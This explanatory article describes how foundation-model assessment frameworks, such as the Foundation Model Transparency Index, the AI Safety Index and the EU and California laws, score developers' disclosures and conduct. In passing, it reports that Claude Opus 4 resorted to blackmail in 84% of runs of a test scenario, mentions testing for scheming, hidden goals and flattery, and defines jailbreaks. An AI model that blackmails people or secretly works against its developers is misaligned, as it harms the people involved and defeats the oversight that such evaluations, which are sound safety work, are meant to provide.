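# Assessment frameworks for foundation models: what they require developers to disclose, and who uses the results

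## What is an assessment framework for a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a company trains on broad data and that other people adapt to many uses. An assessment framework is a published set of criteria for documenting, scoring, testing or regulating such a model or the company behind it. Frameworks range from forms of a page or two that a company fills in about its own work to statutes with penalties.

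### Foundation models and the companies around them

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a powerful but unfinished model that others use as a common base for building task-specific models. They considered "language model" too narrow, because the approach extends well beyond language, and rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey the need for adaptation.

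Lawmakers have since written their own definitions. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which its *Recital 97* ties to "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, keeps the term "foundation model". According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), however, it covers only those who train a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

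A foundation model's developer is the company that trains it and first makes it available. The European Commission's *Article 3* page of legal definitions uses the word "provider" instead. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is a downstream developer. For example, Khan Academy used OpenAI's GPT-4 to build a tutor, Stripe a fraud detection tool and Morgan Stanley an internal chatbot, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). Training a model like GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting one can take little more than written instructions, so a handful of companies build the leading models and thousands of others adopt them.

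That concentration is the main reason to assess the models. Any flaw in a foundation model can pass into every product built on it, and a student using the tutor may not know which model it runs on.

### Transparent, open and safe

Transparency here means how much information about a model and its developer is available to the public. It is different from safety, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, in 1966 the United States began to require a warning on every cigarette packet that smoking may be hazardous to health, which informed smokers of the danger but did not make cigarettes less dangerous.

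*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, draws a further lesson from the same case. Tobacco companies had internal research confirming the harm, yet they lobbied for that single line instead of a stronger warning. A disclosure can be true and still leave out most of what the company knows. The report therefore describes transparency as necessary but insufficient, and calls for independent checks on what companies say.

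The same gap between disclosure and conduct exists in AI. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that a company earns a point for revealing that it does not pay its workers a living wage, because the point rewards disclosure. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature says it intends to create more transparency but concedes that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Critics use the term "transparency-washing" for when a company promotes its disclosures to distract from its power and conduct.

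Openness is different from transparency. A model is open when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. Outsiders can then run the model and inspect it closely, but they may still learn little about how the company made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Conversely, Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, does not release the weights of its flagship model, yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked it among the three most transparent of thirteen developers.

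Risk disclosure is the part of transparency that concerns a model's dangers, though a developer may also make such disclosures privately to a regulator. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Full risk disclosure would include:

- the fact that the developer considered this risk, and the tests it ran;
- any external evaluation, meaning tests by people who do not work for the developer;
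- the risk threshold, or the level of capability at which the developer would add safeguards, delay the release or stop;
- the mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests;
- any incidents after release.

A company could publish all of this about a dangerous model, or none of it about a harmless one.

### From datasheets to statutes

The idea of a standard form for AI came from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test AI. Their questions cover a dataset from its motivation to its maintenance, including who funded it, whether the people in it consented and how much the crowdworkers earned. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers,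 so that the creators of datasets would give enough information. They also grouped the questions by stage of the work, so that creators could reflect on their choices while there was still time to change them. They noted that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

Model cards followed within months. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues posted *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were partly motivated by failures that came to light only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later work with others showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a problem buyers could not have learned about from the documentation.

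The proposed card was a one- to two-page record with nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Its core was test results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and race. Developers could leave out details of the training data that "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques. Seven years later, Wan and colleagues found that training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclose least.

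*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that both proposals have been cited more than 2,000 times and that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, adopted model cards. But the original card suited models with one job. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two samples, for a model that detects smiles and a model that detects toxic comments. The intended use of a smile detector is fairly clear, but a foundation model can end up in products its developer never imagined, so a list of intended uses is much less informative. A card also describes the model itself, with little about how the company behind it behaves.

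Meanwhile some developers were publishing less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or how its dataset was built. Companies that withhold such information say it is proprietary or would be dangerous to release. In October 2023 Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published the first company-wide index, which scored ten developers on 100 points of disclosure. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) then proposed that developers report at regular intervals, as social media platforms do. The proposal built on voluntary commitments that the White House and the G7 had put forward.

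Binding duties arrived in 2025. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September, with effect from January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and as relying on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. That approach depends on disclosure changing what companies do, and the cigarette warning is a reason to check whether it does.

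### Three questions that sort the frameworks

An assessment framework may assess a model, a document or a company. A benchmark suite, which is a fixed collection of tests, measures what a model does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A high score means that a company has promised the right things, but not that it has done them. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades whole companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. The three kinds of assessment can give different results for the same developer, since a careful company may release a flawed model and a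 careless one may write an excellent policy.

The developer often supplies the evidence for an assessment, because nobody else knows what went into the training data or which tests the company ran before release. The weakness is that the company chooses what to report and how.

An outsider can instead score what the company has made public. This is a fair measure of transparency. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2023 index, told Stanford HAI that if a rigorous search finds nothing, "then the company hasn't been transparent about it". It is a much weaker measure of safety, because a reader cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it and didn't disclose it.

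The remaining option is for outsiders to run the tests. The California report distinguishes between contractors, whom the developer pays and may stop from publishing some findings, and independent third parties, who have no such ties. There are thousands of these third parties, from many more backgrounds than a company's own staff. However, they need permission, because many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

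The California report argues that the public should be the default audience for assessment results, since citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. It accepts that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor, such as security details that might help a thief. The EU's AI Act explicitly separates documentation by reader. According to the list of its annexes published by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, Annex XI covers technical documentation for general-purpose models, and Annex XII covers a separate set for downstream developers.

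The table gives one framework for each combination that matters.

| Framework | Under assessment | Evidence from | Result goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards (long model cards) for Claude | Model | Developer | Public |
| HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford | Model | Outsider, testing | Public |
| Pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Model | Outsider, testing | Government and developer, with some results public |
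| AI Act, Annex XI | Model | Developer | Regulator |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Model | Developer | Downstream developers |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Document | Outsider, reading | Public |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company | Developer, or an outsider reading | Public |
| AI Safety Index | Company | Mainly an outsider, reading | Public |
| Safety incident reports under SB 53 | Company | Developer | State government |

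### Four audiences

Published information may not be useful to every reader, because different readers need different things from it. Users need the least detail. They want to know which model a product depends on, what that model does badly, and where to complain or seek redress if it harms them. Mitchell and colleagues also intended model cards for people affected by a model they never chose to use. A job applicant rejected by an automated system could, in principle, use a model card to pursue a remedy.

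Downstream developers have to decide whether they can safely build a commercial product on a model. They inherit its faults, so they need to know which risks the model's developer has reduced and which it has left to them. If an image model readily produces sexual images of children, an example from the California report, every company that has built an application on it has to check its own product. Downstream developers also need notice before the model's developer changes or withdraws a version they rely on.

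A published score is of little use to researchers unless they can check it. They want the code and exact prompts behind a test so that they can repeat it. They also want to know how far the test questions overlap with the training data, since a model may do well on questions it was trained on. Their findings can matter beyond the model they studied, since a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) often works on other developers' models.

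According to the California report, regulators and other public bodies need the information for three purposes. When they buy AI, they need it for due diligence. When they write rules, they need to know what developers already do about safety so they can judge whether a new requirement is necessary. When they enforce those rules, an agency with limited staff needs the information to decide which companies to look at first.

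## What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index ask companies to disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists 100 facts about a developer and its main model, and developers earn one point for each fact they make public. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released the third edition, the latest on the index's website, in December 2025. The 13 companies in that edition scored 40.69 points on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each.

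### One hundred questions

Wan and colleagues sort the indicators by stage. There are 34 on what goes into a model, such as data, human labor, computing power and money. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 are about what happens afterwards: who uses the model, for what, and how the company responds to misuse. Some examples:

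- **Inputs:** "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" and "What is the cost of building the model?"
- **Model:** "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" and "Are the terms of use of the model disclosed?"
- **Use:** "Are misuse incidents involving the model disclosed?" and "What are the 5 largest government contracts for use of the model?"

The Index scores every answer as one or zero, even when the question is open-ended, so the team wrote a rule for each indicator and a sample answer that would satisfy it. For the size of the training data, a developer must state the amount of each type of data to at least one significant figure. The sample answer is 3 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

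The Index does not give points for vague answers. The first indicator covers how a developer obtained its data, and the rule lists methods such as crawling the web, buying licenses and paying people to write examples. Google replied, "We acquire data using most of these industry methods", and received no point, according to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Anthropic received the point, and CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage from the company's system card that names its web crawler, outside suppliers, paid contractors, users who opted in and data generated in-house.

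Some of the rules are lenient. Developers have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. A developer that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used still earns the energy point if it explains what information it lacks and why. A developer can also earn the point for the price of licensed data if it explains that a contract forbids disclosing it.

All indicators count equally. Publishing terms of use, which every company does, earns as much as publishing test results on biological weapons.

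### From invitation to score

The team contacted 23 companies in late April 2025. Seven agreed to write reports on themselves: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. They had four weeks, and up to two more if they asked.

The team considered six of the other companies too significant to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself, using what they had published. These were Anthropic, xAI, Midjourney, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The remaining ten received no score, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia are among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell mainly to businesses, although the three highest scorers in the index are all such companies.

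For the six reports it wrote, the team also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent ran up to ten searches per indicator on each company's own sites. On average, it found information on 13 indicators per company that the human searchers had overlooked, and missed information on eight that they had found. People checked everything the agent retrieved and set all the scores. How much the human searchers overlooked suggests some caution about the first edition, in 2023, when the team relied on its own searches for every company, though companies could contest the results.

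Two team members then scored each of the 1,300 items independently. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. This agreement is good evidence that the rules are clear enough for two people to apply them the same way, though it does little to show whether 100 equally weighted questions are the right measure.

Finally, the team sent each company its draft scores, including the companies that had not taken part. Many replied at length, and on average they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators. These changes raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score therefore depends partly on how much staff time it is willing to spend on the index.

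Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes all 13 reports. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports give a reason for every point awarded or withheld.

### The questions about risk

Eleven of the 30 indicators about the model cover its dangers and what the developer does about them. Several refer to "post-training mitigations". Post-training is the later stage of training, when a developer shapes the model's behavior, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons.

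| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that earned it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | A complete list of the risks considered during development | 9 |
| Risk evaluation | Measured results for most of those risks, published with the model's release | 4 |
| Reproducible risk evaluation | Open-source code and prompts that let outsiders repeat all the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside evaluation before release | The evaluators' names, the terms of their work and any payments | 2 |
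| Contracted risk evaluators | Numbers for all the parties under contract to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Mitigation list | A complete list of post-training mitigations | 8 |
| Mitigations matched to risks | The main risk that each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| Mitigation efficacy | Results of risk tests before and after the mitigations | 3 |
| Reproducible mitigation evaluation | Open-source code and prompts for those before-and-after tests | 0 |
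| Protection against theft | Specific steps to stop anyone copying or leaking the weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | Which harms the developer scores, how, and what result would block, delay or change a release | 7 |

The count for outside evaluation before release follows from the companies' totals, which leave only IBM and Writer with a point there.

Companies disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results on what their models could do. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published test results on those risks when they released the model, and only IBM gave outsiders the means to repeat the tests.

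Timing matters for the risk evaluation point because buyers and users start relying on a model the day it comes out. Google earned only one risk point, for its list of risks. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Google published its document on the capabilities and risks of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after opening a preview of the model to the public.

A developer can also earn points by disclosing that it doesn't follow a practice, because the index scores disclosure, not safety. It gets the point for risk thresholds if it states that it doesn't use any, and all four points for listing, matching, testing and reproducing mitigations if it reports that it doesn't mitigate risk. Similar rules apply to theft protection and to both indicators on evaluators. In total, a developer could earn eight of the eleven points by stating that it had taken no precautions.

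### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same five indicators

The first five rows of the table make up the index's "risks" group, on which the average score was 32%. OpenAI, scored on its model o3, and Anthropic, scored on Claude 4, earned the same three of the five points, for the risk list, the risk evaluation and the contracted evaluators. The two companies had nonetheless published quite different information.

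In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI listed only three categories of risk: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The list was incomplete, because OpenAI's answer to the next question mentioned tests for harassment, bias, hallucination and jailbreaks, but the scorers still gave it the point. Anthropic's list was longer and included nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, suicide, hidden goals and flattery of users.

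Both companies published numbers on their risks. Some of Anthropic's were unflattering. In one test scenario, for example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. The main gap was chemical weapons, for which Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes.

Neither company let outsiders repeat all its risk tests. OpenAI pointed to two public collections of test code, but the scorers noted that these didn't seem to cover some of the risk tests, including one set in a simulated computer network. Stanford CRFM records that Anthropic withheld some tests on purpose, because the material could itself be dangerous and because published tests might end up in training data. The second reason is strong, because a test is much less useful once a model has been trained on the answers. For some risks, withholding the tests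 may be the responsible choice, even if the company scores zero on this indicator.

The missing information on outside evaluators is harder to excuse, because disclosing it wouldn't help a terrorist or a thief. OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Anthropic named the same two institutes and Apollo Research, along with Eleos AI Research, Deloitte and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Neither company disclosed the terms of the evaluators' work, so readers couldn't tell whether an evaluator was free to publish a bad result or whether the developer had paid for the work.

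The scoring isn't always consistent. The indicator for contracted evaluators calls for numbers covering all contracted parties. OpenAI earned that point because the scorers counted two, citing the early access it had given the American and British institutes. But on a separate indicator about special access to the model, the scorers refused OpenAI a point because the two organizations it named might not be the full list.

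Anthropic scored 46 on the whole index and OpenAI scored 35. They got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, one for the terms of its bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws) and one for its policy on deleting users' data.

### What the 2025 scores show

The table gives each company's total and its points in three groups of five indicators. "Data properties" covers the size of the training data, its languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether anyone could rebuild it from the description.

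| Company and model | Report written by | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
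| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 35 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Index team | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Index team | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The companies would rank quite differently if the index covered only risk. Writer finished 37 points ahead of OpenAI overall, but it earned four of the ten points for risks and mitigations, while OpenAI earned seven. Writer's lead came from other areas, including computing power and usage data, where it earned full marks. For readers who care mainly about dangerous capabilities, the individual indicators are more useful than the total.

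Companies disclose the least about training data. The average score for data properties was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely covered other developers' deals with publishers. Across all 34 indicators about inputs, IBM earned every point, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

No company disclosed train-test overlap, the share of test questions that were already in the training data, so the capability results that 12 companies published are hard to interpret. Disclosure has changed only a little since. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analyzed Anthropic's system card for two of its 2026 models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, though it still disclosed more about contamination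 than OpenAI or Google.

Companies disclose nearly as little about the environmental impact of training. Ten companies published none of the key figures. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, but reported a total of zero after counting its clean energy purchases.

A company's score seems to depend more on the kind of customer it serves than on whether its model is open. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against about 30 for the seven that also run consumer apps and 22.5 for the two that serve mostly consumers. Business customers may demand information before they buy because a model's faults carry over into what they build with it. Developers of open models averaged 50 points against 35 for the rest, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged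 about 30. These groups are so small that one unusual company can change an average substantially.

The scores also go out of date quickly. The team assessed each company's main model as of May 2025 and published the results in December. xAI scored zero for both risks and mitigations, but its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, discusses malicious use of its models and loss of human control over them, and describes measurements of how prone they are to deceive or flatter users.

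### Did transparency really fall?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The drop greatly overstates how much companies' behavior changed, because the researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies in 2025.

Only nine of the index's 100 indicators stayed the same as in 2024. Another 55 were new, and the team produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but the new rule requires a list of the abilities it deliberately trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

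The change in companies had an even clearer effect, accounting for about two thirds of the 17-point drop. The nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, and five companies that had averaged over 60 in 2024 were no longer in the index.

Participation also fell, from 14 of the 19 companies that the team asked to write reports in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. Company-written reports averaged 54 points and team-written ones 25, partly because a company can use its report to publish information that no search would find. Mistral scored 55 when it wrote its own report and 18 when the team wrote it. But the companies that don't write reports are also somewhat more secretive. On six indicators that depend on something plainly public, such as downloadable weights or a change log, companies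 that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

The fall in participation matters because it reduces what companies disclose to the public. The average score had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same questions, largely because companies began to write reports, in which each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Companies published this information only because somebody asked for it and they agreed to answer.

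The best evidence for a decline is in specific facts that companies used to give and no longer do:

- AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024, as well as its computing, energy and carbon figures. In 2025 it gave none of these.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. It had also described in some detail how it caught and banned abusive users of GPT-4, but the equivalent document for o3 had much less on the subject.
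- Meta gave both the type and the number of chips that it had used for its earlier model, but only the type for Llama 4. It published no technical report on Llama 4 at all.

In most of these cases, the company had released a new model and disclosed less about it than about the previous one, rather than retracting earlier disclosures. The effect is the same for users of the new model.

Seven of the nine returning companies lost points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each lost fewer than ten, which stricter questions could fully explain. Meta's loss of 29 points and OpenAI's of 14 are stronger evidence of reduced openness, because specific information is also missing from their disclosures. Two business suppliers, IBM and Writer, gained 31 and 16 points despite the harder questions. A fair summary is that some of the best-known developers became more secretive while these two suppliers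 became more open.

The scores of the six companies in all three editions support this reading. Meta and OpenAI scored highest of the six in 2023, with 54 and 48 points, and lowest in 2025, with 31 and 35. Over the same period, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66, Amazon from 12 to 39, Anthropic from 36 to 46 and Google from 40 to 41.

### Why companies keep things secret

Wan and colleagues offer three main explanations for why companies withhold information. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and a list of sources could help the plaintiffs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Developers have also spent heavily on computing and may regard how they use it as a competitive advantage. They withhold information about risk because of liability. If a company publishes a test showing that its model can cause harm, people later harmed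 by the model can cite that test in court.

The liability explanation fits the results well. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which help a company defend itself, but only four published risk results when they released the model.

Companies' explanations for withholding information vary in quality. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon stated for 33 indicators that it doesn't disclose the information publicly. Google withheld information on 30 indicators and gave specific reasons for some. It said that details of its data sources might help someone plant harmful material in them, and that no industry standard exists for reporting environmental impact. It also said that a rival or an attacker could combine a figure for computing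 power with the model's size, architecture and data summary to work out how Google had built the model.

Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a choice, because companies differ so much in what they disclose. If lawsuits and competition made disclosure impossible, no company would do it. Yet in every large group of indicators on inputs, at least one company scored zero while another scored 90% or more. IBM and Amazon both sell mainly to businesses, but their scores were 56 points apart.

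IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so without harming its business. IBM is a weak comparison for OpenAI or Google. It put the cost of its Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million. A company with a cheaper model has fewer secrets worth stealing, and its customers may reward it for being open. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it. Scores differ much less among closer rivals. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek an excellent one.

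Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason to withhold some facts, but both describe how they protect their model weights from theft, where security concerns should be strongest. Six other companies also describe how they protect their weights. This suggests that developers can often describe their precautions in general terms without helping an attacker.

### Objections to the index

Anthropic questioned the value of some disclosures. It told the team that naming its licensed data sources wouldn't necessarily make its development more responsible, and it made a similar point about the number of customers with early access. It also complained that one indicator on mitigations duplicated another on risk tests, since Anthropic tests mitigations by rerunning the same risk tests. The complaint about duplication is partly fair, because a company that keeps its test code private for a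 good reason can lose two points for one decision. The objection about responsibility is weaker, because the index measures what the public can find out. Authors and publishers have an interest in knowing who sold their work to an AI company, whether or not the answer makes the company more responsible.

A company can also learn to give the right kind of answer. In 2025 the team supplied a sample answer to every question for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the sample format. This makes companies easier to compare, and IBM did publish real figures, but part of its 31-point gain may come from following the instructions carefully. Checking a disclosure against a template also has limits. For example, the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are labelled Granite 3.0, but the model under assessment was Granite 3.3.

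Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 edition, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies in the index. The paper discloses this on its first page and states that the team had finalized all scores before he started, that he took no further part in the project, and that his colleague Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. These precautions are sensible, but they don't address any period in which he may have been discussing the job while still working on the index. The team's timeline lists finalizing the scores and writing the paper together, from September to December, so outsiders have to take the team's word that the scores were final before he started at Google.

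Other members also have ties to AI companies. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the index doesn't score, and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which ranks first in the index. Wan and colleagues state that these partnerships had no effect on the results.

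## How do other public scorecards grade AI companies?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, while the AI Safety Index also grades how responsibly a company behaves. The nonprofit SaferAI scores companies' written safety policies, and the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviews what companies publish about the effects of their models after release.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly report card. It covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The institute chose them mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more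 edition because it continued to invest in research.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. These indicators are topics for a reviewer to consider and carry no points, unlike those in the Transparency Index.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at | What mainly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | Tests the company has run |
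| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use | Results and conduct |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The written policy on severe risks | Commitments |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | Strategy and research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, treatment of whistleblowers | Rules and conduct |
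| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reports, lobbying | Disclosure, pledges and political conduct |

Most of the evidence was public, such as model cards, research papers, interviews and press investigations up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters they rarely publish, including whistleblowing rules and payments to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places. Answering probably helped, since it gave reviewers more to credit and is one of the indicators. But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer.

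Seven outside experts gave the grades. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

### How OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment

Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern a company's own tests. One covers whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. Another covers elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may seem less capable than it is, so a careful company also tests a version without those refusals. The third covers human uplift trials, controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm.

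For the other three indicators, reviewers consider whether independent experts check the company's evaluations, whether outsiders can test the model before release, and whether the company pays people who report safety flaws.

Each reviewer assigned to the domain read the same evidence and gave OpenAI a single letter grade for all six indicators together. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could emphasize outside testing and another uplift trials. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The individual grades are confidential, but if three reviewers had given a B- (2.7), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0), the average would have been 2.33, which is a C+.

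A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The published letter grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the scorecard shows a C, although the report's text gives a C+. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below a B-, so it gets a C+.

Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, which partly explains its grade. But no company had run uplift trials on the flagship model under review, and almost none had secured a truly independent check of its evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

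OpenAI also revealed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute criticized this because a model can cause harm inside a company before the public sees it. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others avoided this specific criticism. An index that judges conduct gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their weaknesses, because such an admission can count against them. It would never count against them in the Transparency Index.

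Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, but a reviewer also noted that there was "no independent audit". xAI got a D- after publishing no data on whether its model could carry out AI research. Of the other four companies, all but Meta offered little or nothing to assess and got an F.

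### What counts as information sharing

The information sharing domain is only partly about publishing facts. Two of its ten indicators cover technical documents. The system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before a user types anything, and the behavior specification explains how the model should act and why. Only Anthropic published both. OpenAI published a behavior specification, xAI released some system prompts, and the other six companies published neither.

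Five more indicators cover voluntary cooperation:

- reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process;
- signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
- keeping the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024;
- answering the institute's own survey;
- endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

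The remaining three concern incident reports to governments, leaders' openness about catastrophic risks, and the company's position on AI safety laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B- despite reviewers' criticisms. Reviewers faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for its connection to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund for spending on US elections). They also saw a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says in public and how Google acts politically.

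A developer could therefore answer many of the Transparency Index's questions about data and computing power without improving its grade on this scorecard. It could also gain credit by signing a pledge without giving the public any new information about its model.

### The summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
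|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
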